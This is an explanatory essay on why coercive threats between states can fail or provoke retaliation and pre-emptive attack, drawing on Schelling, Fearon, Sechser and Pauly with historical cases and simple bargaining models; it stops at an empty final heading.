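# Why threats can provoke retaliation and pre-emptive attack

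## What a threat is and why it should work

In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union threatened Finland with war unless it ceded islands in the Gulf of Finland, allowed a Soviet naval base at Hankö and accepted a new border near Leningrad. Finland refused, and on 30 November the Red Army attacked. After more than three months of fighting, Finland gave up more land than Stalin had first asked for, but perhaps 127,000 Soviets had died, a figure cited in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* by the political scientist Todd Sechser.

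A threat is a statement or act telling an opponent that it will be harmed unless it takes, or refrains from, some action. Coercion is the use of threatened or actual harm to change an opponent's choices. The coercer makes the threat, and the target receives it. Threats occur in lawsuits, strikes and kidnappings as well as in diplomacy, but most of the theory comes from the study of international relations, where no higher authority, such as a court or police force, can enforce a settlement. Coercers usually hope to get what they want without a fight, but sometimes the target resists, retaliates or even attacks first.

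Coercion differs from brute force because it requires the target to make a decision. An army can overrun a province and take it whatever the inhabitants want. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, illustrates this with the "come-along" holds of unarmed combat. A blow can disable a man, but making him walk to jail takes a grip that hurts when he stops and eases when he walks. The target must therefore be able to avoid the harm by giving way. The two sides' interests also cannot be wholly opposed, because a coercer that wanted the target's pain for its own sake would have nothing to offer in return for compliance.

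A threat can therefore fail even if the coercer eventually gets its way. In 1990 and 1991, the United States demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait. Iraq stayed, and American forces drove it out after six weeks of combat. Sechser counts the threat as a failure and the war as a success, because the threat was meant to make the war unnecessary.

How a target responds to a threat depends partly on its resolve, meaning how much loss and risk it will accept rather than give way. Coercers cannot see resolve, and targets have good reason to exaggerate it. In 1939, Soviet negotiators tried to measure Finland's resolve by pointing at a map and repeatedly asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns recognized the tactic and refused to cooperate.

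Credibility also matters. It is how likely the other side thinks someone is to carry out a threat or promise. Every threat contains an easily overlooked promise, stated or implied, that the target will escape the harm if it complies. Schelling gives the example of a man with a gun in *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes the unspoken promise that he will live if he stops.

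### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is coercion that aims to stop an opponent from starting something. Compellence, Schelling's term, is coercion that aims to make an opponent act, or stop or undo what it is already doing. Schelling explains the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across a road has made his threat and can sit still, because the other driver must now decide whether to crash. Getting the parked car to move is harder, because the second driver must approach too fast to stop while leaving the first just enough time to pull away.

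The Western garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War was a deterrent that only had to stay where it was, because it was plain what the soldiers would resist. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how a threat meant to prevent an action can give way to one meant to reverse it. The United States had warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive weapons in Cuba, but the warning was unclear or hard to believe, and the missiles arrived. The Soviet Union could then wait, and President Kennedy had to make the next move. He sent the navy to blockade the island and demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the weapons, which it did.

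Compellence usually requires a more specific demand than deterrence. Telling an opponent to go back requires a deadline and a distance, unlike telling him to stay where he is. A coercer also has more trouble assuring the opponent that compliance will be enough. A deterrer confirms his promise every day that he holds his fire while the opponent stays put, but a coercer who demands a mile of ground has no comparable way to show in advance that he will not come back for a second mile.

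For reasons like these, scholars widely believe that compellence is the harder of the two. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists the usual explanations: the coercer has to make the first move, giving in may invite further demands, submission is humiliating, and people resist losses more stubbornly than they pursue gains. Sechser also notes that the two sides may classify the same threat differently. The United States saw its threats against China in the 1950s as deterrent, since they protected Taiwan from attack. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued that Beijing saw them as compellent, an attempt to make it accept the division of its country. A coercer may therefore believe it is only deterring an attack and still meet the kind of resistance that compellence provokes.

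### The cost of resisting

The expectation that threats work rests on an assumption that *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) calls cost sensitivity: other things equal, the more a target expects to lose by resisting, the less it will want to resist. Much research on American public opinion supports this assumption. Support for a military mission tends to fall as casualties mount, steeply with the first few deaths and more slowly after that.

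Nonviolent pressure can also work this way. In June 1945 French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied policy and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. After arguments failed, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army, which depended entirely on American supplies, would get no more of them until the troops left the valley. The French withdrew.

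Suppose a target values what the coercer demands at 20 and would lose 50 if the coercer carried out the threat. The target thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of that happening if it refuses. Its expected loss from refusing is then 0.6 × 50 = 30, compared with 20 from giving way, so it should give way. A more harmful or more credible threat strengthens the case for giving way.

That calculation assumes the target believes the assurance that compliance will prevent the harm. If the target sees a 30 per cent chance that the harm will come even after it complies, its expected loss from complying is 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 35, which is more than its expected loss from resisting. In general, with *v* the value of what the coercer demands, *H* the harm, *q* the chance of harm after refusal and *r* the chance of harm after compliance, the target does better to comply only when *v* < (*q* − *r*)*H*. If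 the coercer seems certain to attack whatever the target does, *q* and *r* are equal, so the threat is credible but gives the target no reason to comply.

### Why war needs explaining

So far the coercer's demand has been fixed, but in practice the two sides can bargain over it, which makes war even more puzzling. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon starts from the fact that war harms everyone who fights it. Two sides that foresee this harm should be able to find a settlement that avoids it.

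Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Both sides would therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70, since B would get more than 30. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width, 20, is the total cost of fighting, which the two sides save and can share if they settle. For a prize worth 1, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and the *c* terms are each side's costs.

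A expects to profit by 50 from war, but this does not explain why it would fight, because it would be better off with a 60–40 split.

Now suppose A threatens something worse, so that war would cost B 30 instead of 10. War is then worth only 10 to B, and the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting widens to between 50 and 90. A can hold out for more, but unless it raises its demands too far, a harsher threat ought to make peace easier to reach.

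The result rests on three assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it. Neither side can prefer an even chance of all or nothing to a guaranteed half of the prize. And the two must be able to divide the prize. Fearon thinks none of these is especially demanding. Even when a prize looks indivisible, the two sides can usually share it through payments, trades on other issues or a lottery. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and avoid wars. Powell (2006) argues that even when a prize is indivisible, there are still bargains both sides would prefer to fighting.

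Disagreement about who would win can hide the range. Suppose A puts its own chance at 0.6 while B puts its own at 0.7. B now wants at least 60 and A at least 50, and no division of 100 satisfies both. Something similar happened before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew things about its own army that Russia did not, but it could hardly share them. The Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining in detail how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

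Fearon concludes that rational states fight for essentially two reasons. They have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they face a commitment problem, in which a deal both would prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, replies that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is almost like explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. His argument limits how well the theory can explain any one crisis, but it does not resolve the original puzzle.

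### When a threat makes war more likely

A threat can fail because the coercer does not know the target's resolve and demands more than it will concede. In that case the threat has not made the target more willing to fight, and a smaller demand might have succeeded. The claim that a threat backfires is stronger, because it means the threat itself made the target more willing to fight or both sides less able to stop. Threatened harm should make resistance less attractive, so for a threat to backfire, something else must outweigh that effect or giving way must no longer offer safety.

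Threats may backfire for five main reasons. The target may doubt the assurance that it will be spared if it complies. The threat may strengthen the target's resolve or its wish to retaliate, which is called provocation. A target that takes the threat as a sign of imminent attack may strike first. A target that expects to be much weaker later may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Finally, a coercer that has limited its own options to make the threat credible may be unable to hold back when the target stands firm.

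More than one of these can be at work in the same crisis. The islands Stalin wanted in 1939 were tiny, but Fearon reports that the Finns believed he would use his new position to press for more. They doubted his assurance, and they also feared that the concession would leave them weaker when the next demand came.

Pre-emption is striking first because one believes that the other side is about to attack. It is easily confused with prevention, which is striking now because one expects the other side to become much stronger later, though no attack is imminent. The usual example of pre-emption is June 1967, when Israel destroyed much of Egypt's air force on the ground while Egyptian troops were massed in the Sinai, although *The Notion of a “Pre-emptive War”* (Kurtulus, 2007) disputes whether that war was pre-emptive. German leaders had a preventive motive in July 1914. Russia's army was growing,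 and they accepted a serious risk of war partly because they expected to be in a worse position if they waited. Fearon doubts that this motive could have produced the war by itself.

Governments tend to prefer the word "pre-emption" because it suggests self-defence. In February 2026 President Trump gave Iran 10 to 15 days to make a deal over its nuclear programme, and Iran replied that its military would respond "decisively" to an attack (DW, 2026). The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, two days after American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva, and Iran struck back at Israel, American bases and Persian Gulf states. American and Israeli officials described the war as pre-emptive. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* notes that their justifications varied. Where those justifications relied on a nuclear weapon that Iran might one day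 build, the motive was preventive.

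## How often threats fail, and when the threat is to blame

The war on Iran in February 2026 followed an American threat, but the threat did not necessarily cause it. Many threats fail without leading to war. In 1968 North Korea seized the American naval ship *Pueblo* and resisted American threats meant to free its crew, yet the two countries did not go to war. Other threats come from governments that already want to fight. Austrian leaders hoped Serbia would refuse their ultimatum of July 1914, because a refusal would help them justify an attack.

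A threat is to blame for a war only if the war would have been less likely without it. Nobody can observe how the same dispute would have gone had the coercer kept quiet. Historians come closest when they find a government that was ready to concede and can tell from its own records that the threat changed its mind. Statisticians can compare disputes with and without threats, provided the disputes were otherwise alike. Suppose war followed 30 of 100 disputes with a threat and 10 of 100 without one. The threats may have caused the 20 extra wars, or coercers may have made threats mainly in the disputes that were already the most dangerous. Experimenters can rule out the second explanation by assigning threats at random, but only with stakes far smaller than war.

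### Sechser's dataset

Sechser collected 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another make some material change, such as giving up land, and threatened force if it refused. The demand had to be explicit, although troop movements could convey the threat. He left out threats between states already at war and threats against rebels or terrorist groups. He also left out Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross into North Korea, because American troops had not yet crossed, so obeying would have required no material change. He included threats that look insincere in hindsight, including possible bluffs and pretexts for war, because the targets could not be sure at the time that they were insincere.

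Sechser recorded whether the target complied in full, in part or not at all. Getting the result by other means did not count as compliance. For example, he coded the American threat of 1979 against Iran as a failure because the threat of force had faded by the time Iran released its American hostages in 1981.

Targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41 per cent. The other 59 per cent include partial concessions and threats that the coercer dropped, so not all of them led to war. Sechser recorded whether the coercer used force in each episode, but his article doesn't give the overall share in which it did.

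In *Standoffs*, a later analysis of the same data, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the coercer used no force. This lowers the success rate to just over 30 per cent, which means that roughly one threat in ten won full compliance only with the help of some force. For example, Czechoslovakia met the Soviet Union's 1968 demand to reverse its political reforms, but only after minor combat, so that threat no longer counts as a success.

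### Why other counts differ

Strong states prevail only a third of the time, according to Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, an introduction to the political scientist Reid Pauly's book of the same name. His figure is lower than Sechser's 41 per cent, perhaps partly because it covers only strong states. In Sechser's data, too, stronger coercers did worse: those that outspent their targets on their armed forces won full compliance in 36 per cent of episodes, against 60 per cent for those that did not.

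The measured failure rate also depends on how researchers find their cases. In *Assumption #2*, Borghard (2021) reviews American threats since the Cold War and finds that force followed nearly all of them, including those against Iraq, Serbia, Afghanistan and Libya. But she largely starts with major American military interventions and looks for the threats that preceded them, which makes it easy to miss threats that made an intervention unnecessary. Sechser's dataset includes successful American threats against Haiti, Yugoslavia and Iraq in the 1990s. Petersen's 1986 dataset counted every war between states as a failed threat, including the 1973 surprise attack on Israel, although Egypt and Syria had made no demand beforehand.

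Researchers can also disagree about whether a threat caused the compliance that followed it. In November 1956 the Soviet leader Nikolai Bulganin hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France, whose troops had landed at the Suez Canal, and both countries withdrew. Sechser counts the threat against France as a success. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) count it as a failure because the two governments very probably withdrew for other reasons. Their study covers only demands backed by a threat to use nuclear weapons. They find ten since 1945 and judge that three plausibly worked. With so few cases, reclassifying one changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

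### Threats that leave no record

In all of these counts, the process that brings cases into the record also affects how they turn out, a deeper problem that social scientists call a selection effect.

Suppose a powerful state wants something from 100 weaker ones. Sixty of them would rather give way than fight, and 40 would rather fight. If the powerful state openly threatened all 100, it would succeed 60 per cent of the time. But 45 of the 60 expect the threat and concede quietly beforehand. The powerful state then threatens only the remaining 55, of which 15 give way and 40 refuse. A historian who counts open threats will find a success rate of 15 in 55, or 27 per cent, even though 60 of the 100 gave way out of fear.

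Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are. Suppose the powerful state can tell that 30 of the 40 stubborn states will never yield, and leaves them alone. It then makes only 25 threats, of which 15 succeed, so the recorded rate is back to 60 per cent. The two biases happen to cancel in this example, but nobody knows how large either is in the historical record.

Fearon showed that selection can make a useful deterrent look harmful. An alliance is a sign that a stronger country cares about the intended victim, so it should deter many would-be attackers. Those who press on anyway are likely to be unusually determined. Alliances may therefore be associated with failed deterrence among the crises that do occur.

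Downes and Glaser apply similar reasoning to nuclear crises. States that care too little about the dispute or are too weak tend to drop out early, so those that remain are fairly evenly matched, and the military balance no longer predicts which will give way. But Downes and Glaser doubt that many states have quietly conceded to avoid a nuclear threat. A target can usually wait to see whether the threat comes and still concede afterwards. Any concession big enough to head off a nuclear threat would also be hard to miss, and they know of none. Small concessions to conventional pressure would be much easier to overlook.

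Sechser and Fuhrmann test whether nuclear-armed coercers, which succeeded in 20 per cent of cases against 32 per cent for other coercers, did worse because they picked harder fights. Only 51 per cent of the nuclear powers' demands concerned territory or leadership, the issues that states are thought to care about most, compared with 72 per cent for other coercers. This measure is crude, since a government may care a great deal about not appearing to back down over a captured ship. But a statistical model that estimated both whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would succeed gave much the same results. Once they allowed for other differences between the cases, the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear coercers was small enough to be due to chance. Their evidence indicates that nuclear weapons do not help a coercer to compel, but it does not show that they make threats backfire.

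### How often threats work

A success rate of 41 per cent is not low for a demand that another state give up something it already has. The true rate for open threats may be higher than some datasets show. Sechser points out that the two standard datasets of international disputes leave out encounters that never came close to fighting, so they may miss threats that targets obeyed at once.

Deterrent threats seem to succeed more often than compellent ones. Sechser cites two studies of threats made to protect another country. Huth (1988) found that about 59 per cent of them worked, and Danilovic (2002), who studied great powers, found that 50 per cent did. Sechser treats the comparison with his own figure of 41 per cent for compellent threats as tentative, because the two types of threat may arise from different kinds of dispute.

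Both studies begin with cases where deterrence was already under strain. Borghard notes that nothing happens when deterrence works well. A government that never seriously considers attacking does not appear in a list of crises, which would make the recorded success rate too low. Lebow and Stein worried about the opposite error, arguing that Huth and Bruce Russett, in an earlier dataset, had credited deterrence with stopping attacks that nobody had clearly planned. Compellence is easier to judge because a target that complies has to do something visible.

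Even a nuclear threat has sometimes appeared to work. In 1969 the Soviet Union wanted China to return to talks about their disputed border. In June Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, but China did not return. In August Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a real strike on those sites, and China returned to the talks. Downes and Glaser count the June threat as a failure and the August one as a success. Sechser and Fuhrmann, whose stricter rule excludes cases with any fighting, count the demand for talks as a failure.

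### Threats too cheap to believe

A threat may also fail because the target does not believe it. Threats are easy to make, so a state that does not intend to fight can make the same threat as one that does. A coercer can show that it is serious by doing something a bluffer would find too expensive or too risky, such as mobilizing an army. Political scientists call this a costly signal.

In Sechser's data, 81 of 162 threats succeeded when the coercer mobilized troops or made some other show of force, compared with only 6 of 48 when it did not. The show of force may not explain the whole difference, because coercers that made one probably cared more about the dispute to begin with.

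President Nixon tried to send a signal of this kind in October 1969 by putting American nuclear forces on alert, hoping that Moscow would press North Vietnam to settle the war. But he didn't want the American public to notice, so he kept the alert so limited that it looked like a bluff. He also didn't clearly connect it to a demand, so Soviet leaders had to guess what he wanted. Downes and Glaser count the alert as a failure, though there is no sign that it made anyone more willing to fight.

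The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues in *Cheap Threats* (2016) that threatening force no longer shows that the United States is determined to win, because drones, contractors, a volunteer army and borrowed money let it use force with little sacrifice. She finds that American threats succeeded in 55 per cent of cases during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards.

In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser is not persuaded by her figures, which rest on 11 cases from the Cold War and eight from later. He thinks three of the Cold War successes are doubtful. One is a nuclear threat that the United States supposedly made to China in 1953, but there is no evidence that it reached Chinese officials. Recoding those three cases as failures cuts the Cold War success rate to 27 per cent and almost eliminates the decline after the Cold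 War.

Sechser also asks why anyone would doubt that a country will use force if force costs it so little. Chamberlain answers that adversaries expect the country to drop a few bombs and then withdraw. Sechser takes this to mean that force is still too expensive, since the long ground campaigns that would frighten a stubborn opponent remain very costly. In 2011 President Obama said publicly that he would not send ground troops to Libya, so Muammar Qaddafi knew how far the United States would go.

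### Strong coercers ask for more

In Sechser's data, threats from militarily stronger coercers failed more often, even though strength ought to make threats more effective. Sechser explains this with a model in which the coercer chooses how much to demand without knowing whether the target is "tough" and would suffer little in a war, or "weak" and would suffer a lot. If the target refuses, the two sides fight for the whole prize.

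Suppose a coercer and a target dispute a prize worth 100, and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war over it. Whoever wins, the coercer would lose 10 from the fighting, a tough target 10 and a weak target 20. The coercer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the target is tough. A tough target expects 50 − 10 = 40 from war, so it will concede up to 60. A weak target expects 30, so it will concede up to 70. A demand for 60 is therefore sure to succeed. A demand for 70 has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding and a 40 per cent chance of leading to a war worth 40 to the coercer, for an average of 58, so the coercer does better to demand 60 and there is no war.

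Now the coercer becomes stronger. Its chance of winning rises to 60 per cent and its cost of war falls to 5, while the target's costs rise to 15 if it is tough and 30 if it is weak. The safe demand is now 75 and the risky one is 90. War is worth 55 to the coercer, so the risky demand brings an average of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 55 = 76, slightly more than the safe one. The coercer therefore demands 90 and accepts a 40 per cent chance of war. It fails more often than when it was weaker, but gains more on average.

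In general, the coercer takes the risk when the probability of facing a tough target is below (*c*<sub>W</sub> − *c*<sub>T</sub>) / (*c*<sub>W</sub> + *c*<sub>C</sub>), where *c*<sub>W</sub>, *c*<sub>T</sub> and *c*<sub>C</sub> are the costs of war to a weak target, a tough target and the coercer. In the example, this threshold rises from 33 to 43 per cent as the coercer grows stronger. The model also implies that threats succeed more often against targets with a reputation for toughness, because coercers demand less from them.

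Stalin's behaviour in 1939 fits this account. He was confident that Finland would not dare to resist, and he moved little from his original demands. Strong coercers may also fail for reasons other than overreach. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, stresses the target's concern for its reputation, which matters more if the target expects further demands.

If the stronger coercer in the example would otherwise have left the target alone, its ultimatum has raised the chance of war from zero to 40 per cent, but it has not made the target more eager to fight. A tough target refuses because 90 is too much, and it would have conceded 75 under the same threat. To show that a threat has backfired in the stronger sense, a researcher would need to find a target that refused terms it would have accepted without the threat.

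## Assurance: whether giving in will bring safety

A target can believe a threat completely and still refuse a demand it could accept, because it expects to suffer either way. Reid Pauly of Brown University shows from captured recordings of their meetings that Iraq's leaders came to this view in the 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq destroyed its illicit weapons and admitted United Nations inspectors, hoping to end the economic sanctions against it, but the sanctions stayed. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In 1998 he stopped cooperating with the inspectors, although he thought American bombing would probably follow, and it did.

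As before, whether the target is better off complying depends on how much compliance lowers the chance of harm. If *d* is the loss from complying, *k* is the loss from punishment, and *p* and *q* are now the chances of punishment after defiance and after compliance, the target does better to comply only when (*p* − *q*)*k* > *d*.

Suppose the target loses 20 by complying and 50 if it is punished. Let *p*, the chance of punishment if it resists, be 0.8, and let *q* be the chance of punishment if it complies. If *q* is 0.1, complying avoids an expected loss of (0.8 − 0.1) × 50 = 35, which is more than 20, so the target complies. If *q* is 0.5, complying avoids an expected loss of only 15, so the target resists, even though the threat is just as believable. The target switches from complying to resisting when *q* rises above 0.4.

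A coercer that meets resistance can threaten a worse punishment, but this works less well when the target expects to be punished even if it complies. When *q* is 0.5, doubling the punishment to 100 raises (*p* − *q*)*k* to 30, which can be enough to secure compliance. When *q* is 0.75, the same doubling raises it only from 2.5 to 5, and *k* would have to exceed 400 before compliance made sense. A harsher threat can even increase resistance if complying means confessing to something the coercer did not know about. The target may then think punishment more likely after compliance than after defiance, which makes *q* larger than *p*, so raising *k* gives it more reason to resist.

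### Why a coercer might punish a target that complied

Pauly thinks targets have good grounds to doubt that giving in will keep them safe. Theorists have often assumed it will, reasoning that punishment takes resources, so a coercer that has got what it wanted should have no reason to carry it out.

The coercer may want a war and be using diplomacy as cover. Japan kept its diplomats negotiating with the United States in 1941 after it had decided to fight. In March 2003 President George W. Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq, but privately held that American forces would enter the country even if he left. Or the coercer may want to make an example of the target. After Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release, to warn others against taking hostages.

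A coercer who sincerely promises safety can also lose control of the punishment. In 1757 a French general granted surrender terms to the British garrison of Fort William Henry. His Native allies had canoed hundreds of miles to fight for plunder, their only pay, and they felt the terms cheated them of it. They attacked the retreating British, causing dozens of casualties. A modern government has a similar problem when it promises to lift sanctions that its legislature controls, or when an ally with larger demands can attack on its own.

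These dangers tend to grow as the coercer tries harder to make its threats credible, which Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. An army on the border shows resolve, but the coercer would also need one there if it had already decided to invade. A broad coalition makes sanctions hurt more, but some of its members may refuse to lift them.

Suppose the coercer in the example sends an army to the border. This raises *p* from 0.8 to 0.95, but it also raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.6. The gap between them halves to 0.35, and (*p* − *q*)*k* falls from 35 to 17.5, which is less than the 20 that the target loses by complying. A target that would have given in to the milder threat now resists. This result depends on how much *q* rises. If the army had raised it only to 0.2, the target would still have complied.

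### Making the promise believable

Coercers often want several things from the same opponent. Suppose sanctions do a government 50 units of harm and are meant to punish both a weapons programme and repression at home. The government would be willing to give up the programme, losing 20 units, but not the repression. Giving up the programme alone gains it nothing, because the sanctions will stay. If the coercer ties 30 of the 50 units to the programme and promises to lift that part separately, giving up the programme becomes worthwhile. Pauly calls this disentangling demands. He adds that it takes political effort, which a coercer bent on punishment would be less likely to make, so separating the demands is also some evidence that the coercer is sincere.

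In the 1970s and 1980s, other governments pressed South Africa to give up its nuclear weapons programme and to end apartheid. Its leaders concluded that giving up the weapons programme would bring no relief from sanctions. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues in the mid-1980s, until Congress passed comprehensive sanctions against apartheid.

New disputes can also spoil an agreement that covers only one issue. In 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil revenue in return for five American detainees. Iran freed them, but before it could use any of the money, Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel. The United States then pressed Qatar, which held the funds, to freeze them again.

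Pauly recommends two other remedies. A coercer can sideline "spoilers", the allies or domestic opponents who might punish the target regardless of any bargain. It can also reveal to the target what it already knows about the target's misdeeds. A suspect is more willing to confess when the police can prove they already have the facts, because confessing then reveals nothing new.

### Libya and Iran

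Pauly finds all of these methods in the negotiations that led Libya to abandon its nuclear programme in December 2003. He argues that no promise could have helped before 1998, because the main American aim was to destroy Muammar Qaddafi's regime. That year, UN sanctions became tied to the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, and American sanctions to Libya's weapons programmes, so Libya could settle one matter at a time.

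In 2003 American and British officials negotiated with Libya in secret, which kept Israeli leaders and hawkish American advisers out of the talks. The officials also showed the Libyans intelligence from inside the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan's black-market network, which had supplied Libya. The Libyans admitted only what they believed the other side already knew, so showing them more intelligence made further admissions safer.

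In Pauly's reconstruction, Saddam's capture nearly kept Qaddafi from giving up his weapons. Qaddafi was ready to concede before it, balked when he saw Saddam on television, and agreed only after another phone call with the American and British side. Vice President Dick Cheney told a simpler story, in which Qaddafi watched the invasion of Iraq and gave up his weapons five days after American soldiers captured Saddam.

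The Libyan evidence for this is thinner than the evidence from Iraq. Few American documents are public, and nobody is sure what became of the Libyan government's archives. Much of the account comes from American and British participants, who had reason to think well of their own diplomacy. Pauly rates both the threat and the assurance as highly credible when Qaddafi gave in, so the case doesn't show that the threat was unnecessary. His best evidence is the order of events. The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 made the threat more credible, but by his account it also increased Qaddafi's fear that the Americans would disarm him and attack anyway.

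Other scholars doubt that Qaddafi gave up much, since his scientists struggled to make their equipment work. Pauly replies that Libya bought weapon designs and a uranium-enrichment plant from Khan as late as 2002, and that its leaders thought they were only a few years from a bomb.

In 2011 American and British air power helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi. Iran saw this happen, yet in 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in an agreement with the United States and five other powers. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) presents the agreement as evidence that assurance works and describes how the Obama administration provided it. American negotiators confined their demands to the nuclear programme and left out Iran's missiles and foreign policy. They also agreed to Iran's demand to separate the sanctions imposed for different reasons. The administration shaped legislation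 to limit how far Congress could interfere with sanctions relief. Iran entered negotiations only after the danger of an Israeli attack had receded, which suggests that fear was not its only reason.

More common explanations are the elections of Barack Obama and Hassan Rouhani and the benefits that the agreement offered Iran. These explanations are hard to separate from assurance, because Obama was both a new leader and the source of the new promises. The United States left the agreement in 2018, well before it went to war with Iran. Pauly accepts that no coercer can guarantee its conduct forever. He thinks targets care first about whether the punishment will stop once they comply, and will accept the risk that the coercer changes its conduct later if the threat is severe enough.

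Two episodes fit his theory less well. In November 2002 Saddam readmitted inspectors although he had little reason to think it would save him, and Pauly says his theory fails this test. In 2003 Iran scaled back its work on nuclear weapons after the invasion of Iraq, although its opponents had not tried to assure it. Pauly notes that Iran's concession was only partial and that some of the programme continued in more deniable forms. A very severe threat can also make up for a weak assurance. If *p* exceeds *q* by only 0.1 but punishment would do 300 units of harm, complying still reduces the expected loss by 30.

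Pauly counts 21 attempts to coerce states over their nuclear programmes, and in 15 of them the target conceded something. That rate looks high compared with the usual figures for compellence, but it includes partial and temporary concessions, and he does not offer it as evidence for his theory.

### Power and restraint in a survey experiment

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro made a coercer stronger in an imaginary crisis while holding everything else constant, which historians cannot do with real crises. They reason that a stronger coercer is more likely to carry out its threat but can also more easily make another demand later. A reputation for restraint, earned by leaving compliant targets alone, should make a coercer's assurances more believable without weakening its threats.

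In March 2018 the researchers asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to act as policy advisers in a crisis set in 2025. China was demanding that the United States recognize its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. If the United States refused, China threatened to put pressure on American forces in the area. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of respondents that China had military superiority in the region, and told the rest that the United States did. They also varied China's record. In the story, China had agreed in 2020 to divide another group of islands with Vietnam, and had since either kept to the deal or pressed Vietnam for more.

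Respondents rated on five-point scales how likely China was to put pressure on American forces if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave way. After adjusting for respondents' backgrounds, Cebul and colleagues found that Chinese superiority raised the credibility of the threat by 0.45 points and lowered that of the assurance by 0.21. A record of restraint raised the credibility of the assurance by 0.35 points and had no clear effect on that of the threat. It also made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

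Chinese superiority also made respondents less willing to resist, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism behind the assurance dilemma, but in this crisis more power still helped the coercer. Cebul and colleagues suggest that more power could hurt a coercer whose threats are already convincing. The typical respondent thought China as likely as not to follow through, so extra power could still make the threat much more credible. The experiment did not test a crisis in which the coercer seemed almost certain to follow through.

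The respondents were ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, and the islands were not American. Cebul and colleagues expect leaders to respond in the same direction, because leaders tend to think further ahead about an opponent's moves. But leaders would also have intelligence reports, advisers and a long history with the coercer, so the effects could be much larger or smaller.

### The fear of further demands

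A coercer may also keep its promise to withhold the punishment and then return with a new demand. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser argues that a target that gives in therefore loses what it hands over and also gains a reputation for yielding. If the coercer makes up for this by asking for less or offering something in return, even a target that cares greatly about its reputation will give in. But strong coercers are more likely to underestimate the damage to the target's reputation, so they compensate the target too little.

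A related model from Sechser's later work on bargaining makes the target's reasoning easier to follow. In the earlier dispute, the prize is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning, and war would inflict losses of 10 on a tough target and 20 on a weak one. If this is the only dispute, the tough target concedes up to 60 and the weak one up to 70. Now suppose a similar dispute may follow, and both sides value it half as much as the first because it may never arise.

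If the weak target concedes 70 now, the coercer learns that it is weak and will demand 70 next time. If it fights, the coercer will think it is tough and demand only 60. Fighting now saves the weak target 10 later, which is worth 5 today, so it refuses any first demand above 65. A coercer that hopes the target is weak should therefore demand 65. If the coercer overlooks the target's concern for the future and demands 70, even the weak target will fight.

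Sechser illustrates the argument of *Goliath's Curse* with Finland in 1939, where Stalin's demands were small compared with the war that followed. One case cannot show how common this pattern is, but *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser, 2018) examined more than 200 coercive threats and found that targets gave in more readily when they had less reason to expect future challenges. According to Cebul and colleagues, the results show that targets resisted more when the coercer was close by, had a history of aggression against them or could project its power. But the data do not record what targets thought of the coercer's promises. Some of these features could also make a threat more believable, which should have encouraged compliance.

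In Sechser's account, the target fights to reduce later demands. Cebul and colleagues think it more often refuses because it expects intolerable demands whatever it does, and so holds on to what it has. They cite Mao Zedong, who concluded that war with the United States was inevitable when American troops crossed into North Korea in 1950, and dismissed American promises of restraint.

Giving in does not always invite more demands. Treisman (2004) argues that selective concessions apparently slowed the break-up of the British Empire, while Habsburg Spain hastened its decline by defending its reputation regardless of the losses. He points out that a concession does not harm a state's reputation if every type of state would make it. Similarly, tough and weak targets in Sechser's model both accept a demand for 60, so accepting it does not show that a target is weak.

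### Too large a demand

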